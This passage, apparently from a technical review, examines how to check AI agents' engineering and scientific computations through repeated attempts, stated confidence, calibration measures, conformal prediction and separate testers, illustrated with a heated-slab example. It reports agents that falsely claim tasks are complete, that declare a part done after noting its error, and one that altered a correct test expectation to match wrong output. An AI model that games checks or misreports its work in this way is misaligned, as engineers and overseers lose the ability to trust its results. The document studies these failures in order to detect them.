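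The most common mistake was in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which can be far larger than necessary. For example, the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through them has a radius of about 5. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents.

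Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But one program accounted for more than half of all failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. Almost a third of the groups of three still failed on some tests.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs by twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain possible if failures were independent. When the same model wrote all five, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

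These were short programs with exact outputs, and simulations may behave differently. Song and colleagues found that 39% to 56% of the MOOSE files that ran to completion described the wrong problem, but they compared each model with the expert reference, not with the other models. In one example of overlap in scientific code, from the graphene project, GPT and Claude both left the density out of the methane equation, so comparing their equations would not have exposed the omission.

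### Making the second computation more independent

Which of the slab's errors a second computation can reveal depends on where it starts.

| Second attempt | Wrong value typed in one run | Solver bug | 0.1 m read as half the thickness | Wrong conductivity in the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same input file, same solver | No | No | No | No |
| Same request, same model and solver | Usually | No | Sometimes | No |
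| First run's specification, different solver | Usually | Usually | No | No |
| Same request, different model and solver | Usually | Usually | More often | No |

The third row assumes the typing error is only in the input file. In the fourth row, the second agent must not see the first agent's specification, code or answer.

A different formulation can remove more of the shared steps. In the slab, the heat crossing each square metre of a plane at distance s from the middle is the heat generated between the middle and that plane, qs. The temperature gradient there is qs/k, and integrating it from the middle to a face gives a temperature difference of qL²/(8k) = 12.5 K. This calculation has no mesh, solver or boundary objects, so an omitted boundary condition can't carry over to it. It still needs the conductivity, which the engineer should take from the request instead of the first input file.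 Changing only the algorithm may not be enough. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, two programs used different algorithms but failed to account for the same arrangement of points. One failed 231 tests, and the other failed 37 of the same tests.

Separate interpretations of the request are harder to arrange. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project that began with two independently written specifications and compared them mathematically before any programming started. In another project, one person wrote all the specifications in three different languages, so only the notation was independent. Asking the same model to reword a request before solving it has a similar weakness.

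Attempts that are more independent also disagree more for harmless reasons. In the seismic comparison, packages differed two to seven times as much on steps that each company defined in its own way as on steps with a published definition. An engineer has to find out whether a difference comes from a mistake or a legitimate choice.

A system can act on disagreement before anyone has found the cause. Knight and Leveson mention the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two programs ran on separate processors. If their outputs differed by more than a set threshold, the system disconnected after a short delay and backup procedures took over. Likewise, when an agent's repeated attempts disagree, the results could go to an engineer instead of to a vote.

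If a simulation takes a day, repeating it ten times may take too long, but repeating only the preparation is quick. *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that planned the same physics analysis 30 times. Most plans shared most of their scientific choices, and the other plans showed which choices varied. An engineer could compare ten specifications of the slab in the same way and settle any disagreement about its thickness or conductivity before starting the solver.

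## Can an agent's stated confidence serve as a warning?

Agents tend to state high confidence in right and wrong results alike, so an engineer can't safely accept slab results that come with 95% confidence and check only those that come with 40%. A reliable confidence figure would be useful because asking for one adds only a line of output, while running an agent ten times costs about ten times as much as running it once.

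### Where a confidence value comes from

The easiest way to get a confidence value is to ask for one, for instance by telling the agent to end its report with the probability that the result is correct. Lin and colleagues note that this works even with models that return only text, but that the values tend to be high, round numbers.

Token probabilities are another source of confidence estimates. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and gives every possible next token a probability before it picks one. If "20" had a probability of only 0.55 when the agent wrote the slab's conductivity, other values were also likely. A developer can also show the model its finished answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of the reply "True". These probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models. They also measure how predictable the text is, not whether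 it is right. An agent that has copied a wrong conductivity of 10 from an old example will probably give "10" a probability near 1 each time it repeats the value.

A developer can also set aside the agent's stated confidence and use a statistical model to predict whether a run is right or wrong from the steps the agent took. The developer fits this model to many finished runs labelled right or wrong, which requires knowing whether each past result was correct.

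### Calibration and ranking

Suppose an agent reports ten results, says 0.95 each time, and is right seven times. Its confidence is 0.25 too high. The expected calibration error (ECE) extends this comparison to agents that give varied numbers. It sorts the results into groups with similar confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |share right in group b − average confidence in group b|,

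where n_b is the number of results in group b and n is the total. If the developer replaces every 0.95 with 0.70, the ECE falls to zero. But all ten results still have the same number, so the engineer cannot tell which three are wrong.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well an agent's stated confidence separates right results from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right result has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every right result has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

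| Stated confidence | Results that were right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for all ten | 7 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Corrected to 0.70 for all ten | 7 of 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 for six, 0.95 for four | 5 of 6, and 2 of 4 | 0.27 | 0.69 |

The agent in the last row has the worst calibration, but it is the only one that helps an engineer decide what to check. Correcting its confidence values would keep that advantage but requires labelled results, because someone has to find out that seven in ten were right.

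### Agents expect to succeed

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured how well agents predict their own success on 100 programming tasks, each with tests that decide whether the finished code works. After one agent attempted a task, another agent running on the same model estimated the chance that the attempt had succeeded. In one version, the second agent saw only the task and the original code. In another, it also saw the finished change. In a third, it had to search the finished change for bugs before giving its estimate. The table shows the average estimates, with AUROC in brackets.

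| Model | Actual success | Before the attempt | After a review | After a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every estimate was far too high, and none separated successes from failures well. Seeing the finished code seemed to make this separation slightly worse, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. In one task, the agent that saw only the request gave a 45% chance of success because the change depended on the exact name of a browser setting. The agent that saw the finished code found it plausible and gave 82%, but the code failed.

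Searching for bugs lowered the confidence estimates, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered them equally for working and failing code. A simple numerical correction to the estimates from the ordinary review would have given better calibration without the extra work. With the other two models, the estimates fell more for failing code, though again the difference could be due to chance.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates partway through each attempt. Claude's confidence fell in 97% of the attempts, on average from 58% after a quarter of the steps to 17% after three quarters. It fell slightly more in attempts that succeeded (46 points on average) than in those that failed (38 points), so falling confidence was no use as a warning.

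These models are about a year old, and newer ones solve more such tasks. As the success rate rises towards the stated confidence, calibration improves even if the agent is no better at recognizing its own mistakes. A higher success rate alone does not improve the AUROC, so the AUROC is the better figure to check when someone calls a new model well calibrated.

### When an agent says that it has finished

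Many agents report that the work is done without giving a numerical confidence. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 customer-service runs by eight models. A database showed whether the agent had changed the booking or issued the refund. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent claimed success. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to explain in its written reasoning why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

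False claims made up almost half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the outcome independently. Advani cautions that telecom was the only domain with such a check and that it differed from the others in other ways. A study of mechanical design more directly tested the effect of checking.

### Agents that design mechanical parts

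*Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and G, 2026) tested agents on building mechanical parts by writing code for a geometry program. The 13 tasks included making washers, stepped shafts and brackets, and changing existing parts. The program could measure the finished solid exactly, and 122 checks compared its dimensions, holes and volume with the request. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max each attempted every task three times under each of three arrangements, for 156 attempts per arrangement.

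In the simplest arrangement, the agent wrote the code once and stated whether the part was done and how confident it was. In another, the system ran the code and returned the measurements of the solid, and the agent could revise its code up to a limit. The system accepted a claim of completion only after the agent had seen the measurements of its latest version. It did not report which checks the part had passed, so the agent itself had to compare the measurements with the request. The last arrangement divided the work among a planner, a coder and a checker, all running on the same model, and the checker decided whether to claim completion.

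An attempt counted as a silent failure if it produced a valid solid, the agent claimed completion, and at least one check failed. Claim precision is the share of completion claims that were true.

| | Single attempt | Measure before claiming | Planner, coder and checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed completion | 98% | 81% | 57% |
| Claim precision | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| Silent failures | 22 (14.1%) | 5 (3.2%) | 4 (2.6%) |
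| Correct parts | 64% | 78% | 62% |
| ECE | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Claim precision in the single attempts was low partly because 33 of the 153 claims came with code that produced no valid solid, a failure that is easy to notice. Of the 120 valid parts that agents claimed to have finished, 22 were wrong without any such sign. The stronger models did better, but even for Claude Sonnet and Qwen, about one such part in ten was wrong.

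Measuring before claiming completion could have helped because the agent received feedback or because it had to wait for that feedback before making a claim. To separate the two effects, the researchers kept the same measurements but let the agent submit new code and claim completion in the same message. Claim precision dropped from 96% to 68%, and silent failures rose from 5 to 14. Feedback alone therefore did little to make the agent's claims more reliable.

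The evidence for this explanation is stronger for claim precision than for silent failures, where the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Qwen had two silent failures with the rule and none without it. For two of the four models, the runs without the rule took place three months after the runs with it, so changes to the models or their servers could have contributed to the differences.

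### What happened to the stated confidence

In the single attempts, the average stated confidence was 0.97, but only 64% of the parts were correct. When the agents had to measure first, the AUROC of their confidence rose from 0.72 to 0.98 for Claude Haiku and from 0.65 to 0.83 for DeepSeek. Claude Sonnet made no errors in that arrangement, so its AUROC could not be calculated. Qwen's claims became more accurate, but its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.50, no better than chance, because it reported a confidence of 1.0 almost regardless of the result.

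Most of the failed attempts never produced a solid, so stated confidence could have a high AUROC just by being low for those loud failures. In the arrangement with a checker, the AUROC among valid solids alone was 0.68, based on only seven wrong parts. Silent failures had an average confidence of 0.93 across the three arrangements.

An agent can also identify an error and still claim completion. DeepSeek made a bushing with a hole that stopped after 15 mm instead of running through all 30 mm. The agent noted from the measurements that the hole was half the required length, but still declared the part done with a confidence of 0.60.

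For the slab, a similar rule could make the agent read back the conductivity, the two face temperatures and the heat flows before it claims a result. Comparing these values with the request would expose all three faults. But the temperature rise itself can't be checked against the request, because nobody asking for it knows what it should be. A request for a mechanical part, by contrast, states every dimension that the checker measures.

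### The blind expert audit

The automatic checks could also be wrong, so a mechanical engineer graded 81 of the parts without seeing their verdicts. These were all 31 silent failures, all 25 wrong parts for which the agent had not claimed completion, and 25 randomly chosen parts that had passed. The engineer was a co-author of the study but had written neither the tasks nor the checks.

The engineer and the checks agreed on 83% of the parts. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64, below the researchers' target of at least 0.8. Ten of the 14 disagreements were about a single bracket. Its description didn't say whether the upright wall stood inside or outside the stated 40 mm depth of the base, and the engineer read it differently from the people who wrote the checks. Without the bracket, agreement was 94% and kappa was 0.87.

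The engineer considered three of the 18 silent failures on other parts to be correct. Accepting those three corrections would lower the rate of silent failures from 14.1% to 12.8% for single attempts and from 3.2% to 2.6% with the rule. Removing the bracket task gives 11.1% and 1.4%, so the benefit of the rule doesn't depend on the disputed part.

The checks also made the opposite mistake. Earlier in the project, the researchers tightened them, for instance by measuring how far each hole extends, and regraded 519 attempts. Eighteen parts that had passed now failed, 17 of them as silent failures, and none changed from fail to pass. Rodrigues and colleagues therefore treat the measured rates as possibly too high or too low. The comparison between arrangements is more reliable than the rates themselves, because there were only 13 tasks and two of them accounted for 19 of the 31 silent failures.

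### Calibrated steps, uncalibrated result

A simulation involves many steps, and an agent could give a confidence for each one. Lin and colleagues use a coin to show that multiplying these values can give the wrong confidence for the final result. Suppose a task has two steps that both succeed if the coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. An agent that gives each step a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated on each step. The product is 25%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time. If instead the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the agent is still perfectly calibrated on each step and the product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds.

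Errors in a simulation depend on each other in the same way. If an agent misreads the slab's thickness, the same misreading can spoil both the mesh and the estimate it uses to check the result. When no later step can repair an earlier one, the correct calculation is

P(all right) = P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right, given step 1 right) × …,

where each factor assumes that everything before it was right. An agent cannot simply report these factors, because it may not know whether an earlier step was wrong.

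An agent could instead estimate its chance of final success directly, without the multiplication. Lin and colleagues had a Qwen2.5-32B agent do this at every step while it looked up answers to 300 questions. Its average estimate was 17 percentage points below the actual success rate at the first step and 32 points above it at the sixth, which few runs reached. The expected calibration error across all steps was a modest 0.125 because the early underestimates and late overestimates partly cancelled.

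Correcting all the estimates with a single formula reduced the ECE to 0.028, a low value, but hardly changed the late overconfidence. A person deciding whether to accept a finished result would see only the late estimates. This Qwen model dates from 2024, so the researchers repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its stated probabilities had a reliably larger squared error than a forecast based only on the number of steps taken so far.

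### Learning from the record of past runs

Statistical predictors can pick up warning signs that the agent's stated confidence doesn't reflect. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) calculated 48 features from the token probabilities in each run, such as how much they varied within a step, how they changed between steps, and how high they were at the start and end. They then used a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these features into a probability that the run succeeded. The table compares the better version of this regression with the agent's stated confidence on three sets of questions.

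| Questions | ECE, stated | ECE, predictor | AUROC, stated | AUROC, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, factual | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert-level | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

Calibration improved much more than ranking. On Humanity's Last Exam, the predictor's expected calibration error was probably low largely because it had learned that most answers were wrong, which the engineer could have seen from the overall success rate.

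How well the predictor works also depends on the kind of task it was trained on. After training on SimpleQA, it worked well on another set of factual questions, but on GPQA its ECE was at least 0.30. Training on seven sets of questions together gave an ECE of 0.118 but an AUROC of only 0.647 on GAIA, a set of tasks that require planning and tools.

Advani found a similar limit with predictors that used the words in each customer-service run. On new tasks from familiar domains, the predictors separated false claims of success from real successes with an AUROC of about 0.83. If people reviewed the 10% of runs with the highest scores, they would find 72% of the false claims, and half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. When a predictor trained on airline tasks judged retail tasks, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new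 domain raised it to around 0.8.

A predictor based on the agent's sequence of actions reached 0.95 in a set of tasks with personal apps. That figure measures how well the predictor separated false claims of success from failures that the agent had admitted. It is less useful than it looks because an engineer already knows about the admitted failures.

### Letting doubt trigger more work

An agent can also use its stated confidence to decide when to reconsider an action, before anyone else sees the result. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) had agents state a confidence and a reason for any doubt with every action, and kept both in the agent's memory. If the confidence fell below a threshold, usually around 0.9, the agent reconsidered the action in light of its stated doubts. It produced three alternatives, and the system chose one by combining their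 confidence with how often they agreed.

This raised the success rate from 63.6% to 74.3% in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents find and move objects, and from 29.3% to 42.9% in a simulated online shop. Confidence at the last step also predicted success well in ALFWorld, with an AUROC of 0.91 for an ordinary agent and 0.97 for the new method. These values are far higher than for programming tasks, probably because the household responds to every action and the agent can often see whether it has reached its goal. A solver that accepts a conductivity of 10 doesn't show the agent whether its result is right.

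Reconsidering can also make matters worse. It often raised the agent's confidence more in failed runs than in successful ones, because the agent convinced itself that a bad plan was good. The method therefore also needs a check from outside the agent. It does nothing when the agent is confidently wrong, since high confidence never triggers reconsideration.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can give an error range with a guarantee, even if the agent's confidence is poorly calibrated. It needs earlier results whose true values are known, and it uses their errors to set the width of the range for a new result.

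Suppose an engineer has 19 earlier simulations with known answers and wants to give a new simulation's result a range that contains the true value 90% of the time. The engineer calculates each earlier error as a percentage of the computed value and sorts the 19 errors by size. If the new simulation is the same kind of case as the others, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions in the sorted list. The chance that the new error is no larger than the 18th smallest is therefore 18/20, or 90%. If that 18th error is 6%, the range for a computed temperature rise of 12.5 K is 11.75 to 13.25 K.

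With n labelled cases and a permitted miss rate α, the engineer rounds (n + 1)(1 − α) up to a whole number and takes the error in that position. A 90% guarantee needs at least nine labelled cases, a 95% guarantee at least 19, and a 99% guarantee at least 99.

The guaranteed range can be too wide to be useful. If four of the 19 earlier results had been off by 50%, the 18th error would be 50% and the range for 12.5 K would run from about 6 to 19 K. Every new result would get the same relative width, including the accurate ones. Widening the range only for doubtful results would again require a confidence signal that can distinguish them from accurate ones. The 90% is also an average over all cases, so the ranges could exclude the true value for every slab with an insulated face and still meet the guarantee if such slabs were rare enough.

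The argument about the 20 positions depends on exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information, so the new case could just as well have been any of the old ones. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes how this condition can fail even when the questions don't change. If developers calibrate the model while it answers alone and then let it read other agents' answers, the guarantee no longer holds. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports that changing the model's runtime settings after calibration has the same effect.

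A new kind of problem breaks the condition more obviously. An agent's errors on 19 heated slabs are a poor guide to its errors on a turbulent flow, where it can choose the wrong turbulence model or stop before the flow has settled. Lin and colleagues mention extensions for some kinds of change, but these don't cover fully history-dependent runs. The labelled cases also have to come from problems with known answers, which tend to be simpler and more familiar than the problems people want to simulate. Calculating exact answers for hundreds of slabs would not make them representative of turbine blades.

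## Can language models test and judge computed results?

An agent can report a wrong result with high confidence, so an engineer needs evidence that doesn't depend on how confident the agent is. A language model can provide some by checking the work. In the simplest arrangement, the agent that wrote the code also tests it. A second agent that had no part in writing the code can test it instead. A model can also judge the finished output without running tests, for example by reading the report or looking at plots.

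As in code verification, a tester can first try the program on an easier problem whose answer is known. For example, a program that can compute the temperature of a new turbine blade should also give 12.5 K for the heated slab. But the tests can be wrong, or too weak to reveal a fault.

### What counts as a useful test

A useful test accepts correct code and rejects faulty code. A researcher can check for both by running the test on a program known to be correct and on versions with planted faults. The table shows the results for four tests of a slab program.

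| Test | Correct program | Source subtracted | Conductivity fixed at 10 | Left face insulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat leaving both faces is 20,000 W/m² | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Mid-plane rise is within 20 K of 12.5 K | Accept | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Mid-plane rise is within 0.1 K of 50 K | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Mid-plane rise is within 0.1 K of 12.5 K | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |

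Only the last test accepts the correct program and rejects all three faulty ones. The heat balance holds for any conductivity, so it can't detect an error there, and the 20 K tolerance is too loose. The test that expects 50 K is based on mistaking 0.1 m for half the thickness. It rejects every faulty program, but it also rejects the correct one, so an agent that trusted it would introduce an error into correct code.

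### The best coder was not the best tester

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, used this definition to measure how well 15 models write tests. Their 17 finite element tasks range from updating the stress in a metal that hardens as it deforms to computing the vibration of a three-dimensional solid. Each model attempted every task five times. In one track it wrote the program from a detailed specification, and in the other it wrote tests for behaviour named in the task. It could not run code in either track.

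A program counted as correct if its output matched a reference program's on every preset input. A test succeeded if it accepted the reference program and rejected all the faulty programs assigned to it. The table shows nine of the 15 models.

| Model | Programs that were right | Tests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
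| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 76.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 36.5% |

Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the most correct programs, but only half its tests succeeded. GPT-5.6 Luna got barely more than half its programs right but ranked third in testing. Much of Fable's low testing score comes from a few tasks. For example, it wrote a correct plate-bending program in all five attempts when it had ready-made helper functions, but none of its plate-bending tests succeeded. Eleven of the 15 models scored zero on tests for the version without helpers.

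The opposite happened with the Specht shape functions, formulas that describe how a triangular piece of plate bends between its corners. Only four of 75 attempts produced correct formulas, but seven models wrote tests for them that succeeded every time. A test can check for properties that the correct formulas must have without containing the formulas, so a model may be able to check a program that it can't write.

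The test score doesn't show whether a failed test rejected the right program or accepted a faulty one. It also covers only the faults the researchers chose. Each task specified what behaviour to test, but an agent checking its own new program has to decide that for itself.

### Agents that test their own code

Hamdi and colleagues then let six of the models run and revise their programs in two agent systems before submitting them. SimpleAgent, which they wrote for the study, lets a model only run Python and submit, and it accepts a submission only if the latest run ended without an error. OpenHands is a general-purpose system with file editing, a command line and a web browser.

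Running the code usually helped. DeepSeek V4 Flash's share of correct programs rose from 32.9% to 65.9% in SimpleAgent. In one exception, GPT-5.6 Luna solved a vibration task in all five attempts without running anything, but in none of its five attempts with OpenHands, although it submitted a program each time.

The researchers reported two measures of success over repeated attempts. Pass@3 is the chance that at least one of three attempts is right, and Pass³ is the chance that all three are. If c of the five attempts at a task were right, the estimates are

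Pass@3 = 1 − C(5 − c, 3)/10 and Pass³ = C(c, 3)/10,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With three right attempts out of five, every group of three contains at least one right attempt, so Pass@3 is 100%. Only one of the ten possible groups consists entirely of right attempts, so Pass³ is 10%.

In SimpleAgent, Claude Opus 5 had a Pass@3 of 96.5% but a Pass³ of 77.1%. Its Pass³ of 78.8% in OpenHands was the highest for any of the six models in either system. GPT-5.6 Luna's Pass@3 rose from 70.6% to 80.6% in SimpleAgent, but its Pass³ stayed at about 38%. For a new engineering result, a high Pass@3 is of little use unless someone can tell which of the three attempts is right.

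Across both systems, the agents submitted 926 programs, of which 249 (27%) were wrong. In all of these failed runs, the agent had checked its work in some way. To find out why the checks had failed, Hamdi and colleagues read failed runs and developed six categories. Three language models, given the reference program and the evaluation results, then sorted the runs into these categories. A run could belong to more than one category.

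| What went wrong with the checking | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests left out relevant cases | 182 (73.1%) | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration program only on a unit cube, and the program failed on a distorted mesh |
| The agent relied on general properties | 175 (70.3%) | GLM-5.2 took a symmetric stiffness matrix and correct rigid-body motion as confirmation, and its program also failed on a distorted mesh |
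| The tests shared a mistake with the code | 71 (28.5%) | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to calculate the expected results |
| The agent changed the test or excused the result | 30 (12.0%) | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| The agent changed the code after testing it | 15 (6.0%) | GPT-5.6 Luna edited a program that had passed, and the new version gave a negative accumulated plastic strain |
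| The tests were too permissive | 11 (4.4%) | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected displacement, so a result of zero would have passed |

More than half of the failed runs (137) fell into both of the first two categories. A slab agent's run would fall into both if the agent checked only the heat balance, and only with both faces at 300 K. That test would not reveal that the program ignored the conductivity or used the left face's temperature for both faces.

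These shares are approximate because the three models assigned identical labels to only 104 of the 249 runs, and GPT-6 Astra decided the rest. The analysis also left out the successful runs. Agents may have tested just as narrowly in those runs but had correct code, so the table can't show how much a particular weakness raises the risk of a wrong result.

Some of the weaknesses have simple remedies. Fourteen of the 15 untested changes happened in SimpleAgent, which checked that the latest run had ended normally but not that the agent was submitting the same program. Fixed code could compare the submitted program with the one last run, and could keep an old test in place until someone justifies changing it. Neither remedy would catch a mistake shared by the tests and the program, such as taking 0.1 m to be half the slab's thickness.

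### A separate tester

The critic in the Paimon study was a separate reviewer that worked mainly by reading. Hamdi and colleagues tried a tester that runs the program. The coder and the tester both receive the specification but keep separate conversations. The tester gets a compiled version of the program, so it can run it but not read its source. It writes tests from the specification, adds more as the work goes on, and reruns them all on every new version. The coder receives written comments and the names of the failed tests, but not the tests themselves. Only the tester can approve a submission.

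They ran this arrangement with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in both roles. The last two rows of the table show the same models writing a program in one response, without running it.

| Coder | Tester | At least one of three right | All three right | Wrong programs, of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | 97.6% | 88.8% | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.8% | 84.7% | 10 |
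| GPT-6 Astra | None | 93.5% | 68.8% | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | None | 93.5% | 79.4% | 11 |

For example, in one run Fable wrote a program to compute how a rubber-like solid deforms under large loads, and Astra tested it. The first version reproduced a known solution for uniform deformation almost exactly, with an error of about 10⁻¹¹. But when Astra tried other loads and meshes, seven of its 15 tests failed. Fable then used Astra's comments to correct the tangent calculation, which the solver uses to find its next step, and the number of failures fell to four.

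Astra then moved every point on the boundary by the same amount. The points inside the solid should all have moved by that amount too, but one did not. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative in the shape functions. The third version passed all 27 tests Astra had written by then and the independent evaluation.

The overall results are less clear. With Fable as coder, adding a tester reduced the number of wrong programs only from 11 to 10, and Pass³ improved mainly because the failures were concentrated in fewer tasks. With Astra as coder, the number fell further, from 15 to 6. Oddly, the weaker test writer made the better partner, but with so few failures the difference between the pairs could be due to chance.

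The testers approved all 16 wrong programs. Fifteen of these were for the Specht shape functions or for the plate-bending task in which the coder had to write those functions itself. Yet both models' tests of the shape functions had succeeded every time in the test-writing track, where the task told them what to test. The models may be able to write a good test when told what to check, but not always think of it themselves. The faults planted in that track may also have been easier to detect than the coder's real mistakes.

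Hamdi and colleagues call this part of the study exploratory. They didn't run Fable or Astra alone in SimpleAgent, so the gain could come from the separate tester, the ability to run code, or the extra computation. They recommend comparing one agent with two on the same budget. A separate tester also has to understand the specification correctly, and different models often make the same mistakes, as the comparisons of repeated attempts showed.

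### Reading a result or running it again

A second agent can check a finished result by reading the report or by repeating the calculation. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, Huang (2026) gave 111 published papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. All the papers used Quantum ESPRESSO, a program that calculates the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. For each paper, a new agent read the text, planned the calculations, ran them and compared the results. The agents tried to reproduce 571 numerical claims and matched 75.8% of them to within 5%.

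The instructions asked only for a reproduction, but the agents raised 88 substantive concerns about the methods in 47 of the papers.

| When the concern arose | Concerns |
|---|---|
| While reading the paper | 3 |
| After a calculation failed | 22 |
| After a successful calculation, when comparing it with the paper | 49 |
| After a further cross-check | 14 |

Of the 88 concerns, 85 (96.6%) came up only after the agent had run something. (The workshop abstract of *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* gives 97.7%, which predates a correction to the count.) One of the few errors an agent caught by reading was an energy of 142 rydbergs for a gas molecule sticking to a surface, which is at least a thousand times too large.

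Running the calculation can expose much subtler problems. A paper on single layers of tungsten disulfide gave 571 meV for the splitting of an energy level, while the agent got 429 meV. The agent's result for a related material, molybdenum disulfide, matched the paper to within 2%, which made a mistake in the agent's method less likely. Huang later added the experimental value, 400 to 410 meV, which also supports the agent's result.

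Nobody had asked the agents to look for faults while they read, so the 96.6% doesn't prove that reading is useless. Huang told another agent to criticise a paper on transistors made of very thin arsenic and antimony, and it listed 14 concerns before using any tool. It then tested some of them, including the concern that the paper's method underestimates the band gap, the energy needed to free an electron in the material. The agent expected a larger gap to make the transistor switch more sharply. The more accurate calculation raised the gap by 68.7%, but the simulated transistor switched less sharply than before. The agent found possible faults by reading, but it had to run the calculation to discover that this expectation was wrong.

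A new result has no published value to compare with, so repeating the calculation has the same limits as any second attempt. But 22 of the concerns came from working out why a calculation had failed, which can be done without a published value.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a larger experiment by alphaXiv, MIT, Stanford and other institutions. For twelve weeks, 936 agents carried out studies, mostly on small language models, and reviewed each other's work. In one test, reviewers that saw only the text of a paper found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. They also raised the same objection to ten of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions openly mentioned the limitation. Such a reviewer is almost useless as a test, since it objects to corrected papers nearly as often as faulty ones.

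One editor turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. According to Maier, 77 of the 156 criticisms that reviewers had labeled major (49%) overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 labeled minor (20%). The reviewers had found many real problems, but their labels were a poor guide to which ones would overturn a conclusion.

Access to the code can help even if nobody runs it. When the reviewers were unavailable, an agent acting as editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious discrepancy in each within 15 minutes. One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer, which someone reading only the paper could not have seen. OpenAI reports a similar benefit for ordinary software, where a code reviewer it trained found more real faults and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole project and run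 the code.

Scripts are better at checking numbers than at checking the conclusions drawn from them. Maier reports that the agents' audits reproduced every claim they tested. But of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in performance. Recomputing the plot from the same data would have shown the same collapse.

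### Scoring a simulation from its plots

Engineers often judge a simulation by looking at its plots, but agents don't always do so. Huang inspected 61 sessions and found none in which an agent opened a figure it had made, noticed a problem and redrew it. *LLM-Assisted Credibility Scoring for Simulation Models from Raw Time-Series via Automatic Visualization* (Shrikant, Andelfinger and Cai, 2026) presents AutoCred, which makes looking at plots a separate step.

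ChatGPT-5.1 reads a description of the simulation and lists the behaviour it should show, with a weight for each item. It also writes a script that draws suitable plots. It then describes what the plots show and gives every item a score from 0 to 1. Fixed code combines the scores for each run and averages them over all R runs:

credibility = (1/R) Σᵣ Σₖ wₖ sₖᵣ,

where wₖ is the weight of item k, sₖᵣ is its score in run r, and the weights add up to 1. Another step checks whether the items, weights and scores are consistent with the description.

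Shrikant and colleagues scored each simulation seven times. The table gives the lowest and highest values.

| Simulation | Credibility |
|---|---|
| Wolves and sheep, both survive | 93.8–95.2% |
| Wolves and sheep, wolves die out early | 9.1–11.0% |
| Flocking birds, realistic settings | 93.8–96.1% |
| Flocking birds, four distorted settings | 9.9–31.3% |
| Asset returns, changing volatility | 96.1–97.5% |
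| Asset returns, constant volatility | 20.6–22.3% |
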